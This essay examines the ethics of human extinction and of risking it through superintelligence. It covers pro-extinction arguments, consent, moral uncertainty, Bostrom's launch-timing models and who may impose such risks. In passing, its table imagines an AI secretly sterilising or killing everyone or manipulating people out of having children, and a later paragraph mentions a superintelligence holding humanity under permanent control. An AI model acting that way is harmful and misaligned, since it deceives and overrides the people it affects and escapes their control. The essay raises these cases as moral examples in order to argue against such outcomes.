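Surveys suggest that few people would want AI to replace humans, though sympathy for AI is fairly common. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey found that 38 per cent of a representative sample of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, but 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Dreksler and her colleagues surveyed 838 members of the American public, whose median estimate of the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100 was 60 per cent. More of them supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such AI, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

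These questions were about building and protecting new minds, not about having them replace us. Someone might want to ban sentient AI out of fear for human safety, or because the machines might suffer. Schubert and colleagues found that people judged extinction quite differently when told that the future would be wonderful, so opinions about replacement might also shift if researchers described successors who were certain to be conscious and happy. Such a question would measure what people think of Shiller's combined premises, but not whether they would trust anyone who promised them such successors.

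## Whether a better outcome would justify causing or risking extinction

If AI successors would be conscious, happy and kind, or if forests would grow back permanently after humans were gone, someone could conclude that a world without humans would be better and still have no right to bring it about. Similarly, a surgeon may not kill a healthy stranger to save five patients with the stranger's organs, even though five people surviving may well be a better outcome than one.

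In a discussion of the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Roberts states the missing premise that pro-extinctionists need to get from the claim that extinction would be better to a duty to choose it. The premise is that which choices are right depends closely on which outcomes are better. If the connection is as close as consequentialists think, anyone able to end humanity would have a duty to do so. Very few pro-extinctionists want that conclusion.

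### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but only "as a result of there being no new people". He therefore accepts a dying-extinction and rejects a killing-extinction, which would frustrate living people's interest in going on living.

The names suggest that early death is all that matters, but consent matters too, and the two can come apart:

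| How humanity ends | Does anyone die early? | Have people agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely decides against having children | No | Yes |
| An AI secretly makes everyone infertile | No | No |
| An AI kills everyone | Yes | No |
| Governments let an asteroid hit that they could have deflected | Yes | No |

The second case is literally a dying-extinction, since everyone lives a full life. But the AI would have deprived every couple on Earth of the choice to have children, and Benatar's duty not to procreate does not permit anyone to sterilise others. An AI that used one-sided arguments to talk everyone out of having children would do almost the same. In the fourth case nobody kills anyone, but the governments fail people they were supposed to protect. Only the first case avoids both problems.

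### Rights, defence and reasonable rejection

If people had an absolute right not to be killed, no benefit could justify causing extinction by killing them. But most people who believe in rights accept exceptions. They would let a police officer shoot a gunman to save his victims, and some would let a government kill one innocent person to save a million. A pro-extinctionist can try to use both exceptions. Killing people might count as defending the animals they slaughter, and the animals harmed by farming far outnumber humans.

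The argument that killing humans would be a defense of animals is better than it may sound, at least for anyone who thinks animals have rights. But defensive killing has to be necessary, and anyone able to kill 8 billion people could close the slaughterhouses instead. It must also target those responsible for the threat, which rules out killing babies and most of the world's vegetarians. The exception for extreme emergencies allows killing innocent people, but only if nothing less drastic would work.

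Contractualists such as Finneron-Burns reach a similar verdict by asking which principles people could reasonably reject. Each living person has an overwhelming reason to reject a principle that lets anyone kill everybody if they are convinced the world would be better for it, and it's hard to find anyone with an equally strong reason to insist on it. A future child born into agony might complain that somebody created her, but her complaint is a reason not to create her rather than a reason to kill people who are already alive.

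Animals are harder for contractualists to account for, because a chicken can't reject a principle. Some contractualists would appoint a trustee to speak for it. A trustee for chickens could reject factory farming, but she wouldn't need to demand anything beyond ending it, such as human extinction.

Consent could make some deaths permissible, but people can waive only their own rights. If 7.9 billion people voted for a painless end to humanity, their consent would not make it permissible to kill the 100 million who did not.

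### What a consequentialist can say

A pure consequentialist can't appeal to rights as an independent limit, but she can count the harm of the killing itself. If the average person has about 40 years left, killing 8 billion people destroys about 320 billion years of life. However, if she believes the future holds trillions of miserable lives, even this loss could seem small.

Her better replies concern what would really happen. An attack that killed 99 per cent of people would cause nearly as much suffering as one that killed everyone, and it might achieve none of the benefit, because the survivors could rebuild a crueller society. People who threaten everyone also make enemies of everyone, including those who might have helped them reduce suffering peacefully. A commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* argues that even a purely suffering-focused view, applied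 impartially, supports strong habits of cooperation and nonviolence.

These replies no longer work if the method is painless and certain, like Smart's weapon. In the same discussion, a reader asks an anti-natalist whether they would push a button that instantly and painlessly ended all life in the universe. The anti-natalist answers, much as Knutsson does, with a parallel case for classical utilitarians, a "utilitronium shockwave" that would kill everyone and convert the universe into pure happiness. The reader wouldn't set it off, "but only because of epistemic humility", and would first consult as many philosophers as possible.

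That answer is honest but alarming, because the victims' only protection would be the doubts of the person at the button. Many people will see this as a reason to reject pure consequentialism. Anyone who still accepts it needs to show that that person should have very strong doubts.

### Moral uncertainty and a choice nobody can undo

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* says that we should take the case for extinction seriously even if it is probably mistaken, because ignoring it could do so much harm. This follows a common approach to moral uncertainty, which multiplies the stakes on each theory by the chance that the theory is right. But the stakes are just as large on the other side, because someone who gives longtermism a small chance of being right must also weigh the possible loss of trillions of good lives. The argument therefore supports further research much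 better than it supports extinction.

Another approach is to imagine a moral parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible we find it, and the delegates bargain. A proposal to kill everyone would lose badly, because equivalence theorists, further-loss theorists and most pro-extinctionists would vote against it. A proposal to let people choose whether to have children would do much better.

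Irreversibility gives even a pessimist a reason to wait. Imagine someone who thinks the future has a 40 per cent chance of being good, with a value of *V*, and a 60 per cent chance of being equally bad, with a value of −*V*. Extinction has a value of 0. If she had to choose now between extinction and survival come what may, she would choose extinction, because survival has an expected value of −0.2*V*. But people who survive might notice that the future is going badly and stop having children. If *d* is the chance that they would do so early enough to avoid nearly all the harm, survival is worth

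$$0.4V-0.6(1-d)V=(0.6d-0.2)V,$$

which is positive if *d* is more than one third. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that the future would be bad would need a *d* of nearly 90 per cent. So the value of keeping the choice open can outweigh moderate pessimism, but not extreme pessimism unless future people are very likely to stop in time.

One commenter on the same post suggests that going extinct might be more prudent, because we know there is great suffering now and don't know whether we can ever end it. But the commenter also points out that extinction might not end suffering, since evolution would continue without us and might produce creatures that suffer even more, with nobody to help them.

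Humanity could also survive and still lose the choice, since a superintelligence could keep us alive under its permanent control. Someone who cares about reversibility should fear that outcome as well as extinction, and both are reasons to be slow to create anything that nobody could switch off.

### The few who have advocated or used violence

In a 1994 statement, the Gaia Liberation Front described humanity as a cancer on the biosphere and called for killing everyone. The statement's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", is also the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children, so it's hard to tell how serious the group was.

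On 17 May 2025, a man attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring other people. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it describes as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. Pro-mortalism usually means the view that it is better to die than to go on living, and Benatar rejects it. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, describes the attacker's philosophies as fringe and the attack as part of a wider trend of violence inspired by nihilism.

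Someone who objects to birth because a child can't consent to it has at least as much reason to object to violence against people who could have consented and didn't. In The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism*, Benatar responds to the charge that his view overlaps with ecofascism by saying that some anti-natalists agree with the "eco" part but aren't committed to the fascism and should oppose it. He compares the overlap to the Nazis' opposition to smoking, which doesn't discredit others who oppose smoking. The anti-natalist in the forum discussion denies that ending humanity is an obligation and complains of groups that "parasitize" the ethic.

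### Risks that build up and risks people take once

Far more people would accept some chance of extinction than would cause it on purpose. Some hope that AI will avert other disasters. Schmidt, for example, would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as we stay in a dangerous situation, and a step risk is one we take once to leave it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) applies the distinction to AI, using Toby Ord's term "transition risk" for a step risk. Nuclear war is a state risk, and launching the first superintelligence is a step that might kill us but might also end the other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

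Whether it is depends on the size of the two risks. Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI comes from *The Precipice*, which he published in 2020, when language models could barely write a coherent essay. The table compares it with his other estimates for the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
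| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

By these figures, the risk to humanity's survival was 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change. Someone who accepts them could not justify AI as a way to protect humanity's survival from climate change, because even if AI removed all of the climate risk, it would add a hundred times as much.

The gamble looks better if AI would also end all the other risks. If we treat the risks as independent, those besides AI come to about 7.4 per cent a century. That is less than the 10 per cent from AI, so over one century it would still be safer to leave AI alone. Over two centuries, the other risks would come to about 14 per cent, which is more than the risk from AI. But this assumes that the other risks stay constant and that an AI that didn't destroy us would remove them completely.

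Later estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Both predate today's AI systems, and all such numbers are informed guesses. Ord said in 2024 that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote his book, partly because very high emissions had become less likely.

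### One per cent against the climate

Suppose building a superintelligence soon would add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction but, if humanity survived, would prevent every death from a warmer climate. The economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that if emissions stayed high and the world warmed by about 4°C, the heat would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100. The table compares that number with the expected loss from extinction, treating a life that never begins as equal to a death. The table's figure of 78 billion future people assumes a steady 6 per cent risk of extinction per century.

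| Who counts | Expected loss from the added 1 per cent | Most that AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 80 million | 83 million |
| The same, and 78 billion future people | 860 million | 83 million |
| The same, and Sagan's 500 trillion future people | 5 trillion | 83 million |

The first row, where the two sides almost balance, overstates how many deaths AI could prevent. Many of the people who would die from the heat in 2090 aren't alive yet, so they don't belong in a row that leaves out future people. The row also assumes 4°C of warming, which is well above current expectations. Bressler estimated only 9 million deaths if the world warmed by about 2.4°C, and 1 per cent of 8 billion is 80 million, nearly nine times as many.

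In the other rows the difference is large. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a dialogue on the blog Cold Takes, illustrates this with a conversation between future people and someone alive today. He is torn between preventing up to 10,000 untimely deaths and cutting the risk of extinction by one hundred-millionth. The second option would help about 100 million of the future people, and they can't see why he hesitates. Narveson could object that the dialogue lets possible people speak, which they could do only if they existed.

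Some changes to the assumptions would reverse the result:

- If another developer would soon build an equally dangerous AI anyway, going first would add little or no risk.
- If AI reduced the risk of extinction from pandemics and war by more than one percentage point, it would make humanity safer overall.
- If the future held more suffering than happiness, the losses in the last two rows would count as gains.
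- If AI also cured ageing, it could save far more people now alive than any climate policy.

### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die unless something changes. The paper considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

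His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

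That figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI would defeat ageing. If AI gave people only 20 more years, the limit would drop to 33 per cent. If it only prevented the 83 million deaths Bressler estimated, and each victim would otherwise have lost 20 years of life, the average person would gain about ten weeks and the limit would be around 0.5 per cent. The paper therefore offers little support for risking extinction to protect the climate.

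"Now or never" is also a false choice, because people can wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's first model of timing, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch and a much lower rate *m*₁ after it, while safety work cuts the risk from AI at a steady rate *r*. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this comes to about 19 per cent. If the risk is already below that, an immediate launch is best for existing people.

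But a constant rate of one death a year for every 40 people would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that because most people alive are still far from old age, so a short delay leads to fewer deaths than the model implies. With the present death rate in the same formula, the best launch risk drops to about 6 per cent.

The answer is very different if we want to maximise humanity's chance of survival instead. Waiting then makes sense while a year of safety work removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. In the table, we assume that the risk from AI starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. For the last row, we use Ord's estimates of the other risks and assume that a successful launch would end them.

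| Aim | Best risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of existing people, with Bostrom's death rate | 19 per cent | None, since the risk is already lower |
| Life expectancy of existing people, with the present death rate | 6 per cent | 4.5 years |
| Humanity's chance of survival | 0.7 per cent | 25 years |

All three rows use the same facts about AI, so most of the difference between a 25-year delay and an immediate launch comes from who is counted.

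Bostrom adds that people should usually wait longer before launch if they care less about distant years, but less long if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he tests a model in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. This makes the delays longer, but not drastically. In his most detailed models, safety research speeds up once people can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely. A badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban.

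*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expects people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway and describes it as "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". A reply defends it as one voice in a moral parliament rather than the right view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

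One of the missing moral problems appears in a footnote, where Bostrom says we can also read the risk as the expected share of people who die. If so, the simplest model treats a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies the same as a certainty that 97 per cent do. Killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would also slightly raise average life expectancy. Hardly anyone would call that permissible, so a gain in life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

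### Who may take the risk for everyone

A patient with heart disease can refuse surgery, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people who are the patients in Bostrom's comparison. Many of them are healthy children, and all of them would undergo the operation at once.

We impose small risks on strangers all the time. A driver on her way to a concert slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes. Most people accept this because they benefit from driving too, the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive, and victims can claim compensation. After an extinction, nobody would be left to receive compensation or change the rules.

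Some contractualists judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand. A vaccine that will kill one child in a million can be acceptable if it gives every child a better chance of living. A defender of AI could similarly argue that if superintelligence improved everyone's life expectancy, nobody could reasonably reject the risk. This is the best argument for acting without explicit consent, but people's prospects differ. If AI added only 20 years to each life, someone with 5 years left would gain on average at any risk below 80 per cent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only at a risk below 22 per cent. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. People may also care more about their grandchildren, or about humanity's survival, than about living for centuries. Even someone who would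 gain from a launch today can object that waiting would give her better odds.

The people taking the risk may also misjudge its size. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. The designers knew far more physics than the islanders and fishermen downwind, but that gave them no right to gamble with those people's health.

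AI developers have an additional incentive to launch early. Binder points out that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, as the table of launch risks also suggests. He therefore worries that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. If a technique makes AI look safe enough for a company's leaders, they may launch the AI instead of waiting until it is safe enough for everyone else.

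Some developers now say publicly that they should slow down. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

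These commitments could reduce the risk, and outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide bad news. But the commitments mostly concern how fast companies should develop AI, and they leave the companies to decide whether to develop it at all. Even a careful company needs permission from the people it puts at risk.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because one person could block a cure for ageing that everyone else wanted. Nobody has consented to the dangers of a world without superintelligence either. A more realistic standard would leave the decision to governments that voters can remove, using risk estimates from people who don't profit from the launch. It would also require a much lower risk than the developers might accept for themselves. That standard would still be hard to meet, because no government represents the whole world, and American voters have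 no authority to accept the risk for people in Nigeria.

A treaty not to build superintelligence would come closer, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview, reports Ord's argument that the United States and China could eventually agree to one. People are sceptical of such an agreement partly because the danger still seems abstract. If progress is gradual, he thinks, governments will be able to see the threat in existing systems. He is less hopeful about an immediate deal on AI that improves itself. If progress suddenly accelerated, the first laboratory to build such AI might be years ahead of the rest before anyone had agreed to anything.
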